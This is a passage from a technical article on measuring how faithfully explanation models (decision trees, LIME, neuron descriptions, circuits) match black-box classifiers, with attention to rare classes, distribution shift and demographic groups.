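Suppose investigators later confirm fraud in 100 of the 10,000 applications. The black box had flagged 80 of these and 120 of the 9,900 honest applications. At those rates, a test set with 1,000 fraudulent and 1,000 honest applications would contain about 812 flagged ones, 800 fraudulent and 12 honest. Flagged applications would make up 41% of that set, compared with 50% in a set balanced by the black box's output and 2% in the original applications.

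The larger problem is the mix within the flagged group. Honest applicants make up 60% of the people the black box flags in reality, but fewer than 2% of those it flags in this test set. If the tree catches 78 of the 80 flagged frauds and 102 of the 120 flagged honest applicants, its true recall is 90%, but this test would put it at about 97%. With so few flagged honest applicants, the test can't show whether the tree flags them too, and those may be the decisions that most need explaining. The analyst would have to weight by the human label, because weighting by the black-box label doesn't change the mix within the flagged group.

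### How researchers score rare classes

One remedy is to report fidelity class by class. Moradi and Samwald (2020), in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, take all the cases that the black box assigns to a class and compute the share that the explanation model assigns to the same class. This is the recall for that class. The fraud tree would score 0.90 on "flag" and 0.95 on "don't flag". Its 490 false alarms lower the "don't flag" score by only five points because that class has 9,800 applications. They don't affect the "flag" score, so a model that flags everybody would get a perfect 1 on it. Moradi and Samwald optimise this score for each class, but their tables report one figure per dataset. For questions sorted into 50 types, that figure is 0.887, which doesn't show how the method did on the rarest types.

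F-scores count false alarms directly. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, recommend "f-score fidelity", the F1 score against black-box labels, for cases where the black box's predictions are uneven. They extracted small decision trees, at most five questions deep, from models that classify people, pictures or texts using thousands of features, such as the words in a post. They tried the trees with the original features and with "metafeatures", which bundle related features together. They also set each black box's threshold so that its share of positive predictions matched the share in the training data, which makes it possible to estimate how a constant model would have done:

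| Task and features | Positive share | Agreement of a constant model (estimate) | Agreement of the tree | F-score of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about atheism, original | 4.2% | 95.8% | 96.4% | 32.7% |
| Users' gender from films watched, original | 28.3% | 71.7% | 75.5% | 34.4% |
| Popular Flickr pictures, original | 36.9% | 63.1% | 63.2% | 0.8% |
| Popular Flickr pictures, bundled | 36.9% | 63.1% | 83.7% | 78.1% |

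On the posts about atheism, an agreement rate of 96.4% is barely better than what never predicting atheism would achieve. The Flickr result is more surprising, because the positive class there is not rare. Each original feature applies to so few pictures that five questions about them pick out very few pictures, and the tree predicts "not popular" nearly every time. Its F-score of 0.8% shows that it failed, although its agreement rate of 63.2% could have been mistaken for a mediocre result. With bundled features, the same method gave a useful tree.

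Ramon and colleagues still used agreement rate to choose the depth of every tree and the number of bundles, "for simplicity". They acknowledge that the F-score would have suited the atheism posts better.

F1 protects against constant models only when it is computed on the rarer class. In a small set of film viewers from the same study, the positive class made up 71% of users. A model that answers "positive" for everybody would have a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of about 83%. The tree with the original features scored 82%.

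Macro-averaged F1 removes the need to choose a class. The fraud tree scores 0.69 on it, and the constant model still scores 0.49 because its F1 on "don't flag" is almost perfect. A macro-average near 0.5 on a two-class problem can therefore mean that the explanation model never predicts one of the classes.

*Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, 2018) uses macro-averaged F1 to score rules that imitate a neural network, which sorts newsgroup posts into medicine, space, electronics and cryptography. The rules scored 0.80. The paper also lists precision and recall for each topic, which are more informative than the F1 score alone. Precision averaged 0.95 and recall 0.69, so the rules rarely gave a post the wrong topic but failed to cover almost a third of the posts.

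Precision is high partly because the data contain about the same number of posts on each topic by human label. For medicine, precision was 0.94 and recall 0.68. If the network also assigned about a quarter of posts to medicine, these figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.4%. If the network assigned only 2% of posts to medicine and these rates held, the same rules would have a precision of about 0.49.

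Local explanation models face the same difficulty, because the analyst fits them to altered copies of a single flagged application. If the alterations are slight, the black box may flag every copy, and a model that always answers "flag" then matches it perfectly without explaining the decision. LORE, which Guidotti and colleagues published in 2018, avoids this by building a balanced neighbourhood of artificial copies with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidates and keeps the best. One version of the algorithm favours copies that resemble the original and get the same answer from the black box, and the other favours copies that resemble it but get a different answer. LORE then fits a decision tree to both groups together, which gives a rule for the decision and the smallest changes that would reverse it.

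A balanced neighbourhood shows what separates the two answers, but the designer chooses its class share, so precision measured there does not carry over to real applications. Balance also does not determine where the copies should lie. Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, object that LORE draws its same-answer copies from around the original case, which may be far from where the black box's answer changes. Their method looks for that point first, by drawing lines from the case to nearby training examples with the opposite label and halving each line repeatedly to find where the label flips. It then samples on both sides of the nearest flip.

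### Text explanations of neurons

The effects of balancing are clearest in research on language model neurons. In these models, a neuron is a small unit that outputs a number, its activation, for each word or word fragment (token) of a text. Researchers can treat one neuron as a black box, with text as input and activation as output. Most neurons are close to inactive on most texts, so "active" is a rare class.

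In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write a short description of each of about 300,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. A typical description is "days of the week". According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), they ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL and, for each neuron, showed GPT-4 the five that activated it most.

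The description is a phrase and doesn't output numbers, so we can't compare it with the neuron directly. Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 the description and asked it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts. The description and GPT-4 together are the explanation model. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, which is 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

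Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* points out that neurons tend to activate rarely, so a handful of random excerpts may contain no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore scored on ten excerpts per neuron, five with very high activations and five random ones. This selection is a form of balancing by black-box label, and it affects correlation as it affects F1. For the fraud tree, the correlation between its flags and the black box's is 0.48 on natural data and 0.85 on the balanced test set.

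Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 on this measure, a level that fewer than 1% of the neurons reached. For each description, they built two sets of test sentences with the help of GPT-3.5, another language model:

1. To look for false alarms, they had it list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each one in a sentence. The neuron should be active on all of them.
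2. To look for misses, they searched a large body of text for passages where the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the description. All of them should.

The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the original pairings did capture something. But the neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 descriptions, F1 was almost uncorrelated with the original score (−0.1), although the original scores were all above 0.8, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation.

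Huang and colleagues explain the gap with an imaginary neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the description is right about them. It fails only on texts that contain "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%. The description will therefore almost certainly get a perfect score, even though one of the two years it names is wrong.

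Their own precision figure also doesn't account for how common each word is in ordinary writing, because the test sentences give every word on GPT-3.5's list the same weight. If "2000" is ten times as common as "2001", the description is right far more often in practice than its precision of 0.5 suggests. The figure of 0.64 measures how well a description's meaning matches the neuron, not how often the description would be right on ordinary text.

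### Deleting and adding labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines which metrics can detect such errors. It starts with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that responds to pets. The description "animals" is too broad, but its recall is 1 because it covers every picture that activates the neuron. "Dogs" is too narrow, but its precision is 1 because every picture it covers activates the neuron. F1 is below 1 for both and reaches 1 only for "pets".

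Two tests are based on this idea. Each starts with the best available description of a neuron and a list showing which inputs fit it.

- The missing-labels test deletes each "fits" label with a probability of one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow.
- The extra-labels test adds "fits" labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad.

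Either change makes the description worse, so a sound metric should give it a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran both tests on real neurons and similar units in eight settings, covering image and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched their descriptions perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell in more than 90% of cases in every version. They tested 18 metrics, and these are some of the results for the real neurons:

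| Metric | Score fell after deleting labels | Score fell after adding labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (the agreement rate) | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |

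AUC is the probability that the explanation model ranks a randomly chosen active input above a randomly chosen inactive one. Like balanced accuracy, it treats the two classes separately, so it doesn't depend on how common each is. Besides F1 and correlation, three metrics passed: cosine similarity, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Cosine similarity is closely related to correlation, and intersection over union always ranks explanations in the same order as F1.

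The failures come mainly from neurons that are rarely active, and the fraud example shows why. If an explanation model flags the same 200 of 10,000 applications as the black box but adds 200 false alarms, half of its flags are wrong. The agreement rate falls from 1 to 0.98, balanced accuracy to 0.99, and F1 to 0.667. If the black box flags only 10 applications and the explanation model adds 10 false alarms, F1 is again 0.667. But the agreement rate is now 0.999, and balanced accuracy is 0.9995, a drop too small to count in the test. On simulated neurons that were active on at least 10% of inputs, every metric except recall could detect the extra labels.

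Failing these tests thus means that a metric barely reacts to a serious error, not that it moves in the wrong direction. A drop of 0.0005 would be informative with unlimited clean data, but with a few dozen or a few hundred test inputs it is too small to distinguish from sampling error.

The last two rows of the table use the same metric, so any difference between them comes from sampling. For the top-and-random version, the researchers used 25 inputs from the most active 0.2% and 25 random ones. The added labels fall on random inputs, nearly all of them outside the sample. If a neuron is active on one input in a thousand, the chance that at least one of the 25 random inputs receives an added label is about 2.5%. If none does, the score stays the same.

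In a separate comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues took units whose function they knew, mostly from the final layers of classifiers, and checked whether each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores near 0, correlation scored 0.877 with uniform sampling and 0.661 with top-and-random sampling. F1 scored 0.814 and accuracy 0.722. They acknowledge that final-layer units may not be typical of the neurons researchers most want to understand. They also consider the two tests a minimum requirement, so a metric that passes both may still have other faults.

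### Later work

Uniform sampling is expensive when people have to judge whether a description fits each input. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) put the cost at about $600 for one description of one neuron in an image model, with three raters per picture. They reduced the cost by using the same correction that recovers the fraud tree's true precision from a balanced test set. Raters mostly see pictures that activate the neuron strongly and that a separate image model scores as likely to fit the description. Answers then get less weight the more over-represented their picture is. This gave the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the ratings, so oversampling the rare class does no harm if the score is corrected for it.

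Using human ratings instead of black-box labels introduces rater error. The raters in that study were wrong about 13% of the time. If a description fits 1% of pictures, a single rater with that error rate would report about fifteen false matches for every true one. The researchers combined several ratings using Bayes' rule, starting from the assumption that a match is unlikely. This cut the number of ratings by a further factor of about five, and the estimated cost of the whole comparison fell from $108,000 to $720.

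Much of the newer work describes the features of sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are designed to activate more rarely than neurons, which makes false alarms even harder to catch. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes software for writing and scoring such descriptions, warned in 2024 that the common scoring methods are biased toward recall and that random counterexamples are "a weak signal for precision". It proposed harder counterexamples, taken from texts that activate similar features.

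Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, extends the constant-model comparison to these tools by testing how high a rule can score using only information about how the test was assembled, without the descriptions. On the top-and-random excerpts for 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, Chen built a predictor that takes each excerpt's average activation and predicts that average for every token. This predictor can't distinguish between words within an excerpt, yet its mean correlation with the real activations was 0.288, against 0.160 for GPT-4 using the descriptions. Telling the top excerpts from the random ones is therefore enough to score higher on this test than GPT-4 did with the descriptions.

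A second case comes from Neuronpedia, a website that stores descriptions of features and their scores. In one of its tests, a language model reads excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. The software happens to mark more tokens in the counterexamples, 3.6 on average against 1.9 in the genuine examples. A rule that only counts marks, given the number in the counterexamples, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that read the descriptions reached 0.838. Using only the unlabelled marks, the rule scored 0.902 on 500 new features, against 0.844 for the language models.

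Chen then rebuilt the test so that both kinds of example had the same pattern of marks. The counting rule fell to 0.499, which is chance. Chen could rerun only one of the original language models, and its score changed by only 0.001, so it had evidently not been relying on the marks. A separate preregistered test, with a different scoring model and 49 features, did not show that such shortcuts change which features rank highest, though Chen warns that it could have missed an effect. The published rankings may therefore well be right, even though the scores don't prove that a description is good. Chen recommends printing next to every published score the best score that a rule can reach without the description. Similarly, an agreement rate of 0.949 means little until the reader knows that a model that never flags anything gets 0.98.

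## On which inputs should the two models be compared?

A fidelity score is the average agreement between the two models over a population of inputs, called the evaluation distribution, so it depends on which inputs are included. The score can change with the share of rare labels, how close the inputs are to a particular case, whether they could occur in reality, whether they resemble the inputs used to fit the explanation model, and which groups of people they describe.

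Suppose that applicants over 65 make up 5% of the lender's applicants. The analyst's tree matches the lender's model on 97% of younger applicants but on only 57% of older ones, which is not much better than tossing a coin. Overall fidelity is

$$0.95\times 0.97+0.05\times 0.57=0.95$$

The tree and the model disagree on 500 of the 10,000 applications. They disagree on 215 of the 500 applications from older applicants, but the overall score doesn't show this.

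The same sum works for any division of the inputs into regions *A*₁ to *A*ₖ that do not overlap. If *μ*(*A*ⱼ) is the share of the evaluation distribution in a region and *F*ⱼ the fidelity there, then

$$F=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mu(A_j)\,F_j$$

High overall fidelity therefore guarantees little about a small region. If overall fidelity is *F*, a region containing a share *s* of the inputs must have a fidelity of at least 1 − (1 − *F*)/*s*. With an overall fidelity of 95%, that minimum is 90% for a region containing half of the inputs, 50% for one containing a tenth, and zero for one containing 5%.

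Fidelity can fall when the population shifts toward such a region. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a theorem about this for errors against true outcomes, and the same averaging applies to disagreement with a black box. Li mixes the original population with extra cases from a region where the explanation is wrong, so that the extra cases make up a fraction λ of the mixture. In the loan example, setting λ to 0.2 raises the share of older applicants from 5% to 24% and lowers the tree's fidelity from 95% to 87.4%.

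In the theorem, a model based on an explanation has an average loss within *ε*₀ of the true model's on the original population, but its loss in the bad region is at least *δ* higher. If a share λ of the population is replaced with inputs from the bad region, its extra loss is at least λ*δ* − *ε*₀. The theorem therefore guarantees only a small extra loss for a small shift, although Li concludes that a small shift is enough to make any single explanation fail. With *δ* = 0.4 and *ε*₀ = 0.01, guaranteeing an extra loss of 0.1 requires replacing 27.5% of the population. A fidelity score remains informative about populations similar to the one on which it was measured.

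### Local fidelity and LIME

An applicant who wants to know why the lender refused her needs an explanation that is right about applications like hers. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) call this local fidelity, which requires the explanation to match the black box's behavior near the case being explained. They add that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, which is true if the explanation matches the black box everywhere. An explanation that matches it 95% of the time on average can still be wrong about applications like hers.

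LIME makes altered copies of a case and fits a small linear model to the black box's outputs for them. To explain how a black box classified a newsgroup post, LIME makes several thousand copies of the post by deleting words at random. It gives less weight to copies that are further from the original. The linear model uses only the presence or absence of a few words, even if the black box uses a more complicated representation.

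As in the general recipe for training explanation models, LIME minimises disagreement plus a penalty for complexity, but it measures disagreement around a single case *x*:

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the black box, *G* the set of permitted explanation models and Ω the penalty, such as a limit on the number of words. The loss is a weighted squared error,

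$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here *z* is an altered copy, *z*′ its description as a list of words, *D* a distance and σ the width of the neighbourhood. With σ = 1, copies at distances 0.5, 1 and 2 have weights of 0.78, 0.37 and 0.02. The designer must choose σ, and a larger value gives distant copies more weight.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorts posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" and is right on 94% of held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. The classifier would probably do badly on text from other sources, despite its high accuracy on the held-out posts.

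Ribeiro and colleagues also describe where the method fails. If the black box is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. If the black box classes sepia-toned pictures as "retro", no list of important patches can explain that, since the tint covers the whole picture. They suggest estimating the explanation's fidelity on the altered copies and showing the user the estimate. This is sensible, but the estimate is again an average, and it is taken over artificial inputs.

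### Errors close to the case

In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) tested whether a good average over a neighbourhood can hide errors near its centre. The data were 2,000 points forming two interlocking half-moons, and the black box was a small neural network that outputs the probability that a point belongs to a particular half-moon. Burger chose 50 locations where this probability was between 0.49 and 0.51, so that a small move could change the predicted half-moon. Around each location, he fitted a logistic model (a linear model that outputs probabilities) to 3,000 random points and tested it on another 4,500.

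| Distance from the case | Share of test points | Mean squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The disagreement score near the case was about twice the score for the whole neighbourhood. The square roots of these scores give the typical gap between the two probabilities, which was 33 percentage points near the case and 23 points over the whole neighbourhood. The overall score is lower because nearly four fifths of the test points lie in the outer region, where the models agree best.

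The last column compares the explanation model with a constant forecast, which gives every point the black box's average output on the fitting points. If *D*(*g*, *f*) is the mean squared disagreement between the explanation model and the black box, and *D*(*r*, *f*) that between the constant forecast and the black box, then

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{D(g,f)}{D(r,f)}$$

Skill works like R-squared, except that the analyst can choose any reference forecast. The explanation models removed about three quarters of the constant forecast's error over whole neighbourhoods, but only about a quarter close to the case being explained, where a user would most want to rely on them.

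When Burger refitted the logistic models to the network's probabilities instead of "yes" or "no" labels, the disagreement near the case hardly changed (0.1093). The information lost in the labels was therefore probably not the main cause.

The experiment was a hard test in other respects. All 50 cases lay on the boundary between the classes. The random points had a standard deviation of one unit in each direction, which is wide for half-moons that together span about three units, and unlike LIME, the fit did not weight points by proximity. A narrower neighbourhood would probably have given better agreement near the case. But the problem can be worse with many features, because random points then rarely fall near the case. With two features and this spread, about 4% of points land within 0.3 of the case. With five features, about one in 8,000 does, and with ten, one or two in a billion. An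 analyst who wants to know the fidelity near a case therefore needs to sample there deliberately.

### Inputs that could not exist

An explanation model learns from the black box's outputs on artificial inputs, some of which may be unrealistic. Craven had this problem with telephone faults, where TREPAN's artificial inputs lowered fidelity. Burger measured how common unrealistic inputs are and distinguished unusual ones from impossible ones.

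Unusual inputs appear when a generator ignores the relationships between features. In a set of breast-cancer records, the average radius and perimeter of the cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. Burger added random noise to these features and counted how many of the new points were unusually far from real ones, using a threshold that about a tenth of real records would exceed. When the noise was independent for each feature, 66.4% of the artificial points exceeded the threshold, compared with 11.7% when the noise preserved the correlation. For two weakly correlated features, the rates were almost the same (7.5% and 7.3%).

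Noise that preserved correlations between features produced impossible inputs about as often as independent noise did. Burger tested both on the Adult dataset, a collection of US census records, using five numerical features: age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. He generated 5,000 artificial people around each of 250 real ones. With independent normally distributed noise, 72.9% of them broke a physical constraint, and with noise that preserved correlations, 73.2% did. Most of these had negative capital gains or losses, which the dataset does not allow. Most real people have zero for both, and symmetric noise makes a zero negative half of the time, so the chance that at least one of the two becomes negative is three quarters. When neighbours were drawn from the 150 most similar real records instead, none broke a constraint.

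The 73% figure applies to these generators and features, not to LIME in general. Burger ran LIME's own generator on six features from the Adult dataset. Only two of them, age and working hours, were numerical, and neither is zero for most records. Only 0.21% of the generated inputs broke a physical constraint, but a check for unusual combinations flagged 35.9% of them, compared with 10.1% of real records.

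An explanation can be correct even if it was built or tested using impossible inputs. A researcher may want to know how a black box reacts to strange inputs, for example to test its robustness. But an explanation meant for real applicants should not depend on how the lender's model treats someone with negative capital gains.

Burger's third experiment measured how much the choice of inputs affects the explanation. The black box was a random forest trained on the six Adult features. For each of 250 people, Burger built six neighbourhoods of 1,500 inputs and fitted LIME's linear model to each. The reference neighbourhood contained complete records of similar people. A second draw from the same records showed the effect of chance. Three others had some or all of their columns shuffled, which kept the individual values realistic but broke up their combinations. The last came from LIME's own generator.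 Burger scored all six explanations on the 50 most similar people among records held back from fitting.

| How the neighbourhood was built | Mean squared disagreement | Most important feature differs from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Complete records (reference) | 0.00642 | – |
| Complete records, drawn again | 0.00642 | 8.0% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 0.00641 | 16.4% |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 0.00658 | 17.6% |
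| All columns shuffled | 0.00656 | 20.4% |
| LIME's own generator | 0.01718 | 90.0% |

Shuffling all the columns changed the most important feature for one person in five, but fidelity stayed almost the same. The linear model's coefficients also moved about three times as far from the reference as they did in the second draw, so chance alone does not explain the change. An applicant could therefore get a different main reason for a refusal depending on how the analyst generated the neighbours, and the analyst could not tell from the fidelity score which reason to prefer.

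LIME's own generator changed both the coefficients and the fidelity, with disagreement 2.7 times as high as the reference. It differs from the other methods in several ways, including how widely it samples, so the experiment does not show which difference was responsible. The test also favoured the other five methods, because it scored every explanation on real people similar to the case, and those methods' neighbourhoods came from such people. Such people are the right test inputs for explaining decisions about plausible applicants, but the ranking might be different for questions about hypothetical changes.

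### New kinds of input

Explanation models can also fail on inputs unlike those used to build them. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) showed this with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer contains attention heads, which determine what earlier parts of a text the network uses to predict the next part. To understand a head, researchers often simplify the long lists of numbers it works with, for example by keeping only the few directions in which the lists vary most. Friedman and colleagues ran the simplified network as a model in its own right and counted how often its predictions matched those of the original.

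The networks were trained on 200,000 strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The task was to predict the closing bracket when its partner was at least ten positions back. The original networks were perfect on familiar bracket patterns and nearly perfect on new ones. The simplified networks, which kept only four directions in one attention head, matched the originals almost 100% of the time on familiar patterns but deviated considerably on new ones. Someone who studied only the simplified version would wrongly conclude that the original cannot handle new patterns.

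By contrast, a different simplification would lead a reader to overestimate the network. Friedman and colleagues forced the head to use only the highest-scoring earlier position. The simplified version matched the original on all test sets except strings with deeper nesting than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better.

The researchers repeated the first test on a larger network that predicts the next character of computer code. They trained it on Java functions and tested it on Java and three other programming languages. Agreement was consistently higher on Java. The largest drop came from simplifying one attention head that seems to copy words from earlier in the text. On repeated words, agreement was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. Agreement did not clearly drop for Java functions with deeper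 nesting, so not every new kind of input lowers it.

One explanation is that the simplification keeps what matters most on familiar inputs. In the bracket networks, the simplified lists still recorded whether a bracket was at an odd or even level, which was enough for the easier strings, but they lost finer details that the network needed for the harder ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this with a network that had learned one easy and one hard feature. When only two directions were kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one, which required at least four directions. The simplified network would therefore get a perfect score on a test set containing only cases that the easy feature can settle.

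Later work found similar failures in full-sized language models. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied circuits, which are small subsets of a model's components that can reproduce its behaviour on a task. Their score is 1 if the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does, and 0 if it does no better than the model with all components switched off. In one task, the model reads what several boxes contain and must say what is in one of them. In a model with seven billion parameters, a circuit found using questions about the first item scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

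The researchers compared 136 pairs of task variants across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, the circuit from each variant also worked on the other. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did. They counted any shortfall larger than sampling noise as a failure, so some failures may be small. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds that a circuit's good average score can hide failures on individual inputs.

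Using a broader mix of inputs helps, but good scores on the mix can mislead a reader into thinking that the model handles every kind of input in the same way. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on an even mix of arithmetic and box questions, and it scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. Yet the circuits found on each task alone hardly worked on the other, scoring −0.17 and 0.12. The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of these two.

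Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, offer a geometric account for sparse autoencoders. A model's activations vary mainly along certain directions, and an autoencoder's features learn to cover the directions that matter on its training texts. On texts in another language, the model may use different directions, which the features cover poorly. Suppose that there are only two directions in total and the autoencoder covers one. If the main direction turns by an angle θ on the new texts, the extra error in reconstructing the activations is

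$$(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)\sin^2\theta$$

where λ₁ and λ₂ measure how strong the activations are along the new main direction and at right angles to it. A turn of 30 degrees costs a quarter of the difference, and a turn of 90 degrees costs all of it. For larger networks, Lim and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of the same form.

Their remedy is to rotate the autoencoder's features towards the directions the model uses on the new texts and then refit them, without changing which features activate on which input. This needs examples of the new texts but no labels or gradient-based training. They report that it matched or beat full retraining on tests that switch features off and measure the effect. The proofs cover only the reconstruction of activations, not agreement on outputs.

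There is also evidence that researchers can sometimes predict a model's behaviour on new inputs by studying it on familiar ones. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined 270 small networks trained to classify bracket strings. Networks with a certain hierarchical attention pattern on familiar strings usually applied a nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. The pattern was predictive even when the network did not rely on it to carry out the rule, so it was a useful sign but not a full explanation.

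Analysts therefore need to test whether an explanation carries over to new inputs. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on how models learn, warns of an "illusion of understanding" when researchers validate an explanation only on the distribution that produced it. An analyst who can query the black box can easily avoid the most obvious version of this mistake by collecting its labels on the new inputs as soon as she has examples of them. Eshbaugh did this with California house prices, and R-squared between a linear model and a neural network fell from about 0.65 to 0.289 on homes in the lowest tenth by income.

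### Groups of people

Lower fidelity on some inputs matters more when those inputs describe a particular group of people. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared fidelity between groups on four datasets. They compared the two sexes on predictions of high income and death in intensive care, five racial groups on predictions of passing the bar exam, and two racial groups on predictions of reoffending.

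The black boxes were a logistic regression and a neural network. Four methods explained each one: two local (LIME and SHAP) and two global (a decision tree and a generalised additive model). A generalised additive model adds up one curve per feature. SHAP splits an output into feature contributions that add up to it exactly.

The main measure is the overall fidelity minus the fidelity for the worst-served group. These are the results for the neural networks, in percentage points:

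| Task | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The gaps were mostly smaller for logistic regression, where LIME's largest was 2.0 points. SHAP had no gaps when it used all the features, because the researchers scored local explanations only at the case itself, where SHAP's contributions add up to the black box's output by design. Gaps appeared when they limited SHAP to some of the features.

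The large gaps for the bar exam depend partly on how the researchers trained the network. About 95% of the students passed, so the researchers duplicated the records of those who failed until both outcomes were equally common. Without this step, LIME's average gap between groups fell from 12.2 to 2.9 points. A network trained that way predicts a pass for almost everybody, so an explanation model can easily agree with it in every group, as with any rare class. The dataset also has five groups, and the worst of five noisy scores tends to look bad even if the true scores are equal.

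The group with the lowest fidelity is not always a minority. For the global methods, it was the largest group in seven of sixteen combinations of dataset, black box and method. It must also have been the larger group in LIME's income result, where its fidelity was 6.9 points from the average and the gap between the sexes was 20.6 points. With two groups, the lowest-fidelity group's distance from the average equals the gap between the groups times the other group's share of the data, so the other group made up about a third of the data. Since about two thirds of the people in the dataset are men, LIME described the network's decisions about men less well. A comparison with the average can therefore greatly understate the gap between groups.

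### From fidelity to fairness

An auditor who can't see inside a black box might use an explanation model to judge whether the black box is fair. One common measure of fairness is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in how often they get a favourable answer. If a lender's model approves 60% of younger applicants and 40% of older ones, its gap is 20 percentage points.

Balagopalan and colleagues prove a simple result about the error in this audit. Let *B*(*x*) be 1 if the lender's model approves an applicant and 0 if it refuses, and *E*(*x*) the same for the tree. The tree's error, *E*(*x*) − *B*(*x*), is then 1 for a false approval, −1 for a false refusal and 0 for a match. The tree's approval rate in any group is the model's rate plus the group's mean error. Subtracting one group from the other gives

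$$\text{gap}(E)-\text{gap}(B)=\text{mean error in group 1}-\text{mean error in group 2}$$

so the audit is wrong by exactly the difference in mean errors.

Ordinary fidelity doesn't distinguish false approvals from false refusals. For the 5% of applicants over 65, the tree has a fidelity of 57%, so it disagrees with the model on 43 out of every 100. If all 43 are false approvals, and the tree's errors for younger applicants cancel out, the tree approves 83% of older applicants. That is 23 points above its approval rate for younger applicants, whereas the model's rate is 20 points lower for older applicants. If the 43 errors are instead split evenly between false approvals and false refusals, the tree shows the correct 20-point gap, although it is almost useless for explaining any single decision about an older applicant.

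Equal fidelity does not guarantee a correct audit either. The tree could match the model on 95% of each group but make only false approvals among the young and only false refusals among the old. It would then show a gap of 30 points. An auditor should therefore compare both fidelity and mean error between groups. For LIME on the income data, the fidelity gap between the sexes was 20.6 points, but the gap in mean error was only 0.8. LIME gave nearly the right difference in average predicted probability, but it was much less reliable for individual men than for individual women.

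### Attempts to close the gaps

Giving smaller groups more weight when fitting the explanation model does not reliably close the fidelity gap between groups. Balagopalan and colleagues repeated cases from the smaller groups until all groups were equally large, then fitted new decision trees. This made no significant difference for most datasets, and it widened the gap substantially for logistic regression on the intensive-care data. A likely reason is that a short tree has only a few splits. If two groups need different splits, balancing changes which group gets them but does not add any.

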